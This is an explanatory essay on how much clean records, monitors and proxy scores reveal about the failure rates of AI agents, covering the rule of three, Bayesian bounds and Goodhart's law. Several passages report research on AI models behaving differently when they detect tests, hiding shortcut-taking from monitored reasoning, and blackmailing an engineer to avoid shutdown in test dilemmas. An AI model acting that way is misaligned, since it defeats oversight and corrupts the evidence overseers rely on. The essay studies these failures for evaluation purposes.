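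Any reading simple enough to use is itself a proxy. For Mythos Preview, the internal method found clear awareness of being tested that the model didn't mention in 6.5% of turns. In 0.8% of turns, the model mentioned a test but the method didn't find clear awareness, and in 0.3% both happened. The method therefore found clear awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model wrote that it might be in a test. Relying on the 6.5% figure requires knowing why. The method may miss most awareness, in which case the true rate could be far higher than 6.5%. Or a model may be able to write about tests without the internal state that the method looks for.

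Changing an internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the patterns associated with evaluation awareness, and safety-relevant behaviour changed. This suggests that the patterns influence behaviour rather than just accompany it. Changing the patterns also allows another kind of paired run, in which the input stays the same and only the model's evaluation awareness differs. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview included experiments that inhibited these patterns.

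The method could help with signs that engineers can't remove from a test because they don't know about them, but its results can be ambiguous. If the model behaves worse after the intervention, the cause may be that it no longer classifies its situation as a possible test, or that the intervention damaged something else it needed. If its behavior doesn't change, the model may act the same whether or not it detects a test, or the intervention may have only partly suppressed that detection.

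## How much a clean record shows

A record without failures is evidence against any hypothesis under which the agent would probably have failed by now. Statisticians can calculate how strong this evidence is if the sessions are independent, each has the same probability of failure, and somebody notices every failure. But the record can't distinguish an honest agent from one that cheats only when nobody is watching.

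### The rule of three

If an agent fails in a share p of sessions, one session goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent sessions all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

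p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a clean record of n sessions would occur less than 5% of the time if the failure rate were above 3/n. As with the confidence interval for the refund replies, the 95% confidence level describes the method, not this particular agent.

After 300 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. After a million, it is three failures per million sessions, which still allows 1,500 failures a day at 500 million sessions a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero.

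A system that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, it might still misgrade work as often as about once in 930 runs.

If the true failure rate equals the 3/n bound, the next n sessions have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. So after a clean year, a failure the next year could still be very likely. An operator needs three clean years at the same volume to show, with 95% confidence, that the expected number of failures next year is at most one.

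### Failures that the monitor misses

So far, every failure has come to light. A real monitor has a sensitivity s, the share of real failures on which it raises an alarm. The probability that a session contains a failure and triggers an alarm is then p × s, so the rule of three limits p × s to 3/n, and the bound on the failure rate becomes

p ≤ 3/(n × s)

Staff can dismiss false alarms, so a record is clean here if no alarm turned out to be a real failure. The table shows the bound after a million such sessions.

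| Sensitivity | Upper bound on failures per million sessions | Failures a day at 500 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Unknown | No useful bound | No useful bound |

The refund monitor that let 95% of bad replies pass has a sensitivity of 0.05. If nobody knows a monitor's sensitivity, it could be one in a million or zero, and then even an agent that fails in every session might leave a clean record. The monitor that Frias audited raised no alarm for any of 56 edits that changed the meaning. If those edits are typical, its sensitivity is at most about 5% by the rule of three, but the bound on failures requires a minimum sensitivity, which the audit doesn't provide.

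A single figure for s can also hide differences between types of error. If a monitor catches 90% of wrong replies but misses every payment to the wrong person, a clean record puts an upper limit on the rate of wrong replies but not on the rate of wrong payments.

### The argument from safety engineering

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

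In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish the level of reliability such software needs. They also rejected two alternatives. The first, reliability growth models, extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but this also requires too much testing. The second is to run several separately written versions of a program. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, independently of each other, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. However, different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

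The same problem arises if the shop adds a second monitor. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise found that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels with a scientific justification "relatively modest". Modest levels can still be worth demonstrating. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce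 risk if they merely follow a standard.

A popular AI service collects evidence much faster than an aircraft. At 500 million sessions a day, it reaches three billion in six days. But any failures affect real customers, and a person or program has to check each session. Developers also replace their models every few months, and strictly speaking, the record starts over with each new model.

### What prior knowledge adds

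The rule of three ignores everything the shop knew before the first session. Bayesian inference uses such knowledge by starting from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that the next m sessions all go well after k clean ones is

(k + 1) ÷ (k + m + 1)

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance that a million clean sessions will be followed by another million is only about 50%. Under that prior, the expected failure rate before testing is one half. Few people would expect a professionally built agent to fail that often, so most assessors can justify a better prior. But their evidence rarely justifies a full probability distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield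 and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic result among all the priors that fit those beliefs.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the unstated part of a prior can matter. In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 requests correctly. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 requests without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst about the rest, it takes 46,861, so an assumption about the exact shape of the prior had replaced about nine-tenths of the testing.

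They also discuss what to do after a failure. Developers tend to want to fix the fault and start a new count. A more cautious approach is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, this requires 9,229 requests in total instead of 4,602. The same choice arises when a company patches an AI agent after an incident.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the testing required. In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to know how confident to be that it fails at most once in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts 75% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000 and 25% just above one in 10,000. After n clean sessions, the confidence is

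0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ ÷ (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ)

The Bayesian probability reaches 95% after about 20,500 clean sessions, while the rule of three requires 30,000 to support the same limit at 95% confidence. Unlike that confidence level, the Bayesian percentage is the assessor's degree of belief, and it is only as good as the evidence for the starting probability of 75%.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

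The calculation above assumes that sessions are independent. Salako and Zhao model an assessor who allows that one failure may make another right after it more likely, so that failures cluster. If the assessor gives clustering a probability of 1%, the worst case is complete clustering, where the sessions in a test either all go well or all fail. A thousand clean sessions then give no more information than the first.

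The table applies their formulas to the same example. In the last column, the assessor is 75% confident that the system has no faults.

| Clean sessions | Independence certain | 1% doubt about independence | 1% doubt, system may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | 79% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

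If the assessor slightly doubts that the sessions are independent, confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, and then collapses. A system that fails once in 100,000 sessions should have failed about ten times in a million. A clean record of that length is therefore very surprising even for the good system the assessor had in mind, and it starts to suggest that something is wrong with the record. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may all have been easy, or that the program that checks the results may be missing failures.

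The collapse in confidence depends on the pessimistic assumption that the good system is no better than one failure in 100,000. The assessor's stated beliefs allow this assumption, but someone with good reason to think the system might be far more reliable needn't lose confidence. In the extreme case, the system might be fault-free, and a long clean record doesn't count against that possibility. Confidence still levels off at 98.7%, because the assessor can't tell from the record whether the system is fault-free or its sessions all succeed or fail together.

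Salako and Zhao think a simple program that shuts down a nuclear reactor could realistically be free of faults, but not a self-driving car, which relies on machine learning. By the same reasoning, the shop's small payment gate might be free of faults, while its language model almost certainly isn't. A million clean sessions can therefore justify more confidence in the gate than in the agent.

A few failures can even help, because they show that the tests aren't all easy and that the checker can detect a failure. Confidence can then eventually approach 100%, although this takes many more good sessions. If the shop's monitor has never caught anything, the shop has a reason to test it.

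### Forecasting from near misses

A record of passes and failures leaves out how close each session came to failing. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, the same message may lead to a failure on one attempt and not on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a message's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the message produces the behaviour in question. Researchers can estimate it by sending the message many times, or calculate it for a specific output from the probabilities the model gives each word.

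Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few messages with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one message in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so −ln(−ln Q(n)) plotted against ln n is roughly a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest values in a test set and extended it to larger numbers of messages.

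For example, the shop might send each of 1,000 test messages many times and find that one message in 100 makes the agent pay wrongly at least 0.034% of the time, and one in 1,000 at least 1.8% of the time. The values of −ln Q are 8 and 4, so the value halves when the number of messages grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the forecast is 2 for one message in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which means those messages would make the agent pay wrongly at least 14% and 37% of the time. If the shop had sent each of the 1,000 messages only once, it would probably have seen no failures.

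Accuracy varied a lot between settings. An error of 1 in the table means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 means it was wrong by a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful output | Four Claude models, 100 to 1,000 test queries, 10,000 to 90,000 later ones | Within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, average error 1.7 |
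| Share of queries likely to produce a revealing keyword | 100 to 1,000 test queries | Average error 0.84 to 0.76 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful output | 1,000 test queries, up to 500,000 later ones | Average error 1.3 |
| Highest probability of useful harmful instructions | Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeated sampling | Average error 0.17 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions | Average error 0.06 |
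| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | The same model and kind of question | Average error 1.05 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast harmful outputs for 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. But for specific harmful outputs, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of those forecasts must have been very far off. In that setting, 34% of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error.

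The low forecast errors for misaligned answers come from multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently in open-ended situations. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the forecasts account for more messages but not for a change in what people write.

### Making rare failures common

Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than putting an upper limit on it. With direct sampling, the relative error is about 1 ÷ √(n × p), where n is the number of runs and p is the failure rate. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the example of a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, whose rate takes about ten million runs to measure with a 10% error. For a failure that happens once in a billion runs, the same precision takes about 100 billion runs.

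Importance sampling needs far fewer runs to estimate the rate of a rare failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of a model to produce the failure often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model is to produce the same output. If the copy issues a double refund in 20% of runs, and the original is a million times less likely to produce each of those runs, the original's rate is 0.2 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in five million.

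Yang and colleagues want to estimate risks such as an agent deleting a database, but they tested the method on simpler events whose probabilities they could verify, such as a particular word appearing in a short text or a classifier rating the text as profane. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2, and more than 300 events, the rarest with a probability of about one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from the trained copy typically put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16.

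The main danger is that the original model can fail in ways the copy rarely does. The estimate may then be far too low, and the samples may give no sign of it. Reichherzer and colleagues found this in tests on short pieces of code, where one importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the rate they measured directly.

One method for estimating rare failure rates compares a model before and after safety training. It reverses the change that the training made to the model's word probabilities, and continues past the original model until failures become common. It then works out how quickly the failure rate changes along this path and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which were as low as a few in 100,000. One of the other four was about an eighth of the measured rate. Each set of estimates required only about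 1,000 labelled outputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B.

Both methods keep the prompt fixed, so they don't show how often customers will write a dangerous prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates how often rare prompts cause a behaviour, without access to the model's internals. Simulating ordinary use becomes less informative as failures get rarer, a limit the paper notes for OpenAI's method of predicting how its models will behave after release. All these methods need a definition of failure and a way to recognise one, so they can estimate a rate for double refunds even when none have been seen, but not for a kind of harm nobody has thought of.

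### Three assumptions about capable agents

The first assumption is that future situations resemble past ones. *SCARCE* describes the users of an AI service as a large majority who mean no harm and a small minority of attackers. If one session in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers succeed 10% of the time, the failure rate is one in a million, and there is a 37% chance that a million sessions will include no failures. If somebody then publishes the attackers' method and attackers account for one session in 100, a service with 500 million sessions a day will have 500,000 failures a day, even though the agent hasn't changed.

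Independence is also doubtful. Copies of an agent share the same weights, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. If sessions come in groups of 1,000 that succeed or fail together, perhaps because the agents in a group all read the same web page, a million clean sessions amount to only 1,000 independent observations. The bound rises from three in a million to three in 1,000, and the failures it allows rise from 1,500 a day to 1.5 million.

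Finally, a clean record is evidence only about opportunities for harm that have already arisen. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the most severe risks may appear only in a few specific situations. If the agent could have made a large payment without approval in only 20 of a million sessions, the shop has 20 observations of how it handles that power. If it misused none of those opportunities, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 14% on its misuse rate. If it has never had the opportunity, the record provides no bound. For an agent that responds to signs of being watched, the relevant opportunities are those where it sees no such signs.

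### Claims that survive

A clean record can still rule out frequent failures, even if the monitor is poor. If a million independent sessions produce no confirmed alarm, and the monitor catches at least 0.3% of the failures in question, then a failure rate of one in 1,000 is implausible under the same conditions. The shop can establish that the monitor catches at least that share with a fairly crude test.

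The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a more precise claim has to state its conditions explicitly. The shop might write: "In November, version 3 of the agent handled a million refund requests, and no alarm turned out to be a real failure. In a separate test, the monitor caught at least 70% of wrong payments. If the requests were independent and the wrong payments in the test were typical, the agent's rate of wrong payments was at most 4.3 per million."

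If the 70% is also a 95% lower bound, the shop can be at least 90% confident in the combined result, rather than 95%, because either bound may be wrong. To extend the claim to December, the shop needs evidence that the agent, its permissions and the customers' requests have stayed much the same.

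## What happens when the proxy becomes the target

The shop's managers might start using the similarity score to improve the agent. They could train the agent to score higher, or test 20 versions and keep the one with the best average. Both methods put optimisation pressure on the score, meaning that training, selection or search pushes it upward. High scores may then be weaker evidence of good replies than when the shop only monitored them.

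### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". For example, a central bank might notice that inflation rises and falls with the amount of money in a certain kind of account, and try to control inflation by limiting those accounts. Customers then move their money elsewhere, and the amount in those accounts no longer tracks inflation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

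Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and the shop could run into all of them.

Regressional Goodhart happens because every proxy contains some error. The version of the agent with the highest average similarity probably gives fairly good replies and also happens to phrase them like the approved texts. Part of its lead comes only from phrasing, so its replies will be a little worse than the shop expects.

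In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range of scores but not at the top. Replies that score 0.85 may well be better than replies that score 0.50, because many of the lower-scoring ones are off topic. An agent that scores 1.00 every time sends approved sentences word for word, even when they don't fit the customer's case.

Causal Goodhart happens when a proxy is correlated with a goal but raising the proxy doesn't bring about the goal. For example, agents that know the returns policy tend to answer correctly and also to use the policy's wording. Training an agent to use that wording raises its proxy score without teaching it when a refund is due.

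Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with a different goal. If the shop pays its supplier a bonus for an average score above 0.95, the supplier gains from high scores whether or not customers get their money. An agent with its own aims could be in the same position if high scores kept it in service.

### How much of a gain is real

Write M for the proxy, G for the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the discrepancy between them:

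M = G + ξ

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimisation as keeping only the candidates with the highest M. The model is the same whether a training algorithm or a manager selects them.

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of one point. If the shop keeps the best 1% of versions by M, they score about 3.8 points above average on the proxy and 1.9 points above average on the goal. Half of the apparent gain is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula. For a high threshold m,

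average G when M > m ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy, and c is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. With a = b and c = 0, the result is m ÷ 2. If c is still 0 but the discrepancy has three times the standard deviation of the goal, then b = 9a and only a tenth of the gain is real.

With normal distributions, selecting on a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal never makes the proxy harmful, but it does make the proxy less useful for choosing among the remaining versions. In the example, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all versions but about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest proxy scores, because those versions have similar scores and differ mostly in ways the proxy doesn't measure.

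The outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy ξ is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1, and some version has a proxy score of at least 11. A perfect version needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to reach that score, and a worthless one needs at least 11. If ξ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller discrepancy is about 40,000 times as likely as the larger one, so the score is strong evidence that the version is perfect rather than worthless. If ξ follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^2.5, the smaller discrepancy is only 1.27 times as likely. For a score of at least 101, the ratio is 1.03, and the score is almost no evidence about the goal.

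El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed this combination of a bounded goal and a power-law discrepancy. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal first rises, then falls sharply to the level that random selection would give. If the goal instead has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, very high scores mostly come from very good candidates, and the proxy becomes a better guide to the goal as selection gets stricter.

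Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into four cases:

| Case | As selection on the proxy gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Proxy and goal stay correlated among the selected candidates, and the average goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
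| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum |

The example with two normal distributions is benign, and the one with a bounded goal and a power-law discrepancy is weak. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong case, in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. As the threshold m rises, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the rate at which the discrepancy's tail thins out. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. A thinner tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so the risk depends on how the discrepancy relates to the goal as well as on how heavy its tail is.

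The names can be confusing because El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined "weak" and "strong" by the correlation among the selected candidates. By their definition, the bounded goal with a power-law discrepancy is a strong case because the correlation turns negative.

They also suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. If proxy and goal have a correlation of ρ, the share of candidates kept should not fall below √(1/ρ² − 1). That share is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the trouble began only when about one in four million candidates was kept, while the rough limit would have been closer to one in 256.

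A proxy can have a correlation of 0.8 with the goal and still be unsafe to maximise, as a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows. They drew 100,000 recommendation algorithms and gave each a true score based on the satisfaction of a simulated user. The proxy score underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes, but otherwise worked like the true score. The algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best algorithm had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

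The shop's score is a cosine, which can't exceed 1, so theorems about thresholds that rise without limit don't apply to it directly. Its reliability near 1 depends on which agents score that high. If they are agents that copy approved sentences regardless of what the customer bought, the score is least reliable at the top of its range.

### When one thing costs another

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that a proxy can also fail without any randomness, because improving what people measure can use up resources that something else needs. In the shop, x might stand for how closely the agent follows the approved wording and y for how carefully it checks orders. The true value is x + y, and neither can fall below 0. The agent's time and training are limited, so only states with

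2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

are feasible. The shop can't easily measure y, so it maximises x. The table follows one possible route from the state (3, 3).

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the shop has spare resources, so raising x increases the true value. After that, raising x means giving up more and more y for each unit gained. The final increase in the proxy, from 4 to 4.25, lowers the true value by 1.75. But if the shop starts from (2, 2), where the true value is 4, it ends at the same point with a true value 0.25 higher than at the start. Whether maximising the same proxy under the same constraints does harm or good therefore depends on where the shop starts.

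Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who introduced this model in 2020, proved that maximising a proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value. If an unmeasured feature were still above its minimum, someone could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy couldn't have been at its maximum. The theorem assumes that every feature requires resources and that increasing any measured feature raises the proxy. The theorem alone doesn't show that the result is bad, since the unmeasured features might not matter much.

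To close this gap, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true value, the states within the budget that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, even when the features' lower limits are ignored. Moving forever in one direction would therefore break the budget or lose too much value. Under this condition, optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that some unmeasured feature can fall far enough.

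Neth thinks the condition is too weak, because in practice features may not be able to fall far enough. The example satisfies Compactness, yet the shop that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because y cannot fall below 0. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower bound. If the true value were 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, every state would keep its rank and maximising x would do the same damage as before, but Compactness would fail.

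Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some unmeasured feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state, because it drives all the unmeasured features to their minimum. The example satisfies this condition, since the best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a true value of 6.64. Actual Balance also implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. That condition holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2).

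Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for the shop because someone can argue about it without a formula for the true value. The manager only has to ask whether the current agent is better than the best possible agent that never checks an order. If it is, and checking orders competes with scoring well, pushing the similarity score to its limit will do harm. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm begins.

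Neth also compares the loss with the cost of measuring the true value. Maximising x instead of the true value loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If finding out the true value and maximising it would cost less than that, the shop should do so, wherever it started.

### Evidence from training

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a proxy fails under pressure, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers then train a language model to score highly on it. The three researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the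 large model's score roughly followed

d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a deployed ranking system. The system's stated goal was to show useful content, but it learned from clicks and other quick interactions. Clicks rose and the standard accuracy metrics stayed stable, while session quality, retention and users' trust declined. The system was showing more sensational and repetitive items, then training on users' reactions to them. The problem took several weeks to notice, partly because different teams owned the long-term metrics and rarely sampled them. This is one practitioner's account,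 and it gives no figures for the size of the changes.

In one training run, Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, which people use for monitoring (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

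A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour probably got worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

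Training a model to pass a test can also fix the tested behaviour and little else. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first wrote thousands of scenarios much like the test dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which an assistant behaved well. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

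| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the assistant discussing its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so this table alone makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

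Another training set contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Just three million tokens of this data improved the test result as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. Two models can therefore score nearly the same on a test even though one behaves better elsewhere. To interpret a low rate of misbehaviour, an assessor needs to know how the developer achieved it.

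### Choosing among versions by their scores

Using a measure to choose between versions of an agent can make it less reliable, even if the shop never trains on it. Suppose 20 versions of the refund agent each give a wrong reply 2% of the time, and staff check 200 replies from each. Any one version has only a 1.8% chance of making no mistakes in that check, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is about 30%. With 100 versions, it is 83%. If the shop deploys a version because its record was clean and then applies the rule of three to the same 200 replies, it gets an upper bound of 1.5%, which is below the true error rate, because the rule assumes that the record wasn't chosen for being clean.

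Selection can also favour faults that a test doesn't detect. If a developer discards every version that its monitor flags, the bad versions that remain are the ones the monitor misses. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider many rounds of such selection. Their alignment drift hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed, unreliable measures.

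Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose there are many agents, each with its own memory, and every update makes 1% of the aligned ones misaligned. The developer's checks catch nine in ten of these, which the developer replaces with aligned copies, but the checks never catch the tenth. Each update therefore leaves one in 1,000 of the aligned agents permanently misaligned, so about 10% of all the agents are misaligned after 100 updates and 63% after 1,000.

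In this calculation, all agents are equally likely to drift. When Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how easily they drifted, misalignment spread much more slowly, because removing misaligned agents also removed those that drifted most easily. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But when few of the initial agents were slow to drift, much more misalignment built up before the drift slowed down.

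They also built a toy model of training with four adjustable numbers, one of which made the detector overestimate alignment. Each correction made the model more aligned but also slightly increased the overestimate, and alignment eventually fell to zero. When they added a penalty for making the detector less accurate, alignment no longer fell to zero. A real detector might have this protection if it relies on the same internal features that the model needs for its tasks.

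Clymer and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument. They compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room, an unusual state that random changes tend to destroy. But a system that is misaligned and hides it well is also in an unusual state, so random changes ought to destroy that state too. Their argument also needs a claim such as, for instance, that there are many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and as far as they know nobody has tested this.

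The evidence so far gives the hypothesis little support. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which nobody trained to be harmless or honest, appears mostly benign. In a quick experiment by Clymer and colleagues, repeated fine-tuning produced little drift in a large Llama model, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents and guess that it will prove either inaccurate or harmless, but they don't rule it out for more capable systems. Selection can make a measure unreliable even without steady drift, as the example of the 20 equally good agents shows.

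### Held-out measures

The most direct protection is a held-out measure, which the developer keeps out of training and selection so that it can still serve as a check. The separate audits served as this check for Kutasov and colleagues. The shop could train on similarity scores and have staff check a random sample of orders to see whether customers received the right refunds.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable each time the shop uses it to reject one version and try another, because the shop is then selecting for versions that do well on that measure. Fresh data corrects for luck. If one of the 20 agents made no mistakes in its first 200 replies by luck, it will make about four in the next 200. But fresh data of the same kind doesn't help if the agent has learned to do well only on what the staff check. The shop then needs a different kind of measure, such as asking customers a month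 later whether the money arrived.

Holding a measure out of training also has a drawback, because training on it might have produced a better agent. Suppose half of the versions that the shop might produce are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones pass a held-out test. By Bayes's rule, a version that passes has a 90% probability of being good. If the shop trains on the test, every version may pass, and a pass is then no evidence that a version is good. But if the training also makes 95% of versions good, customers are better off than they were with the held-out test, though the shop can't learn this from the test. Developers who want both a good agent and evidence that it is good therefore have to keep some measures out of training.

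### Several proxies

A developer can also require a system to do well on several proxies at once, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining them to reduce the error. In the example with two normal distributions, half of the gain was real. If the shop instead selected on the average of four proxies with independent discrepancies of the same size, 80% of the gain would be real.

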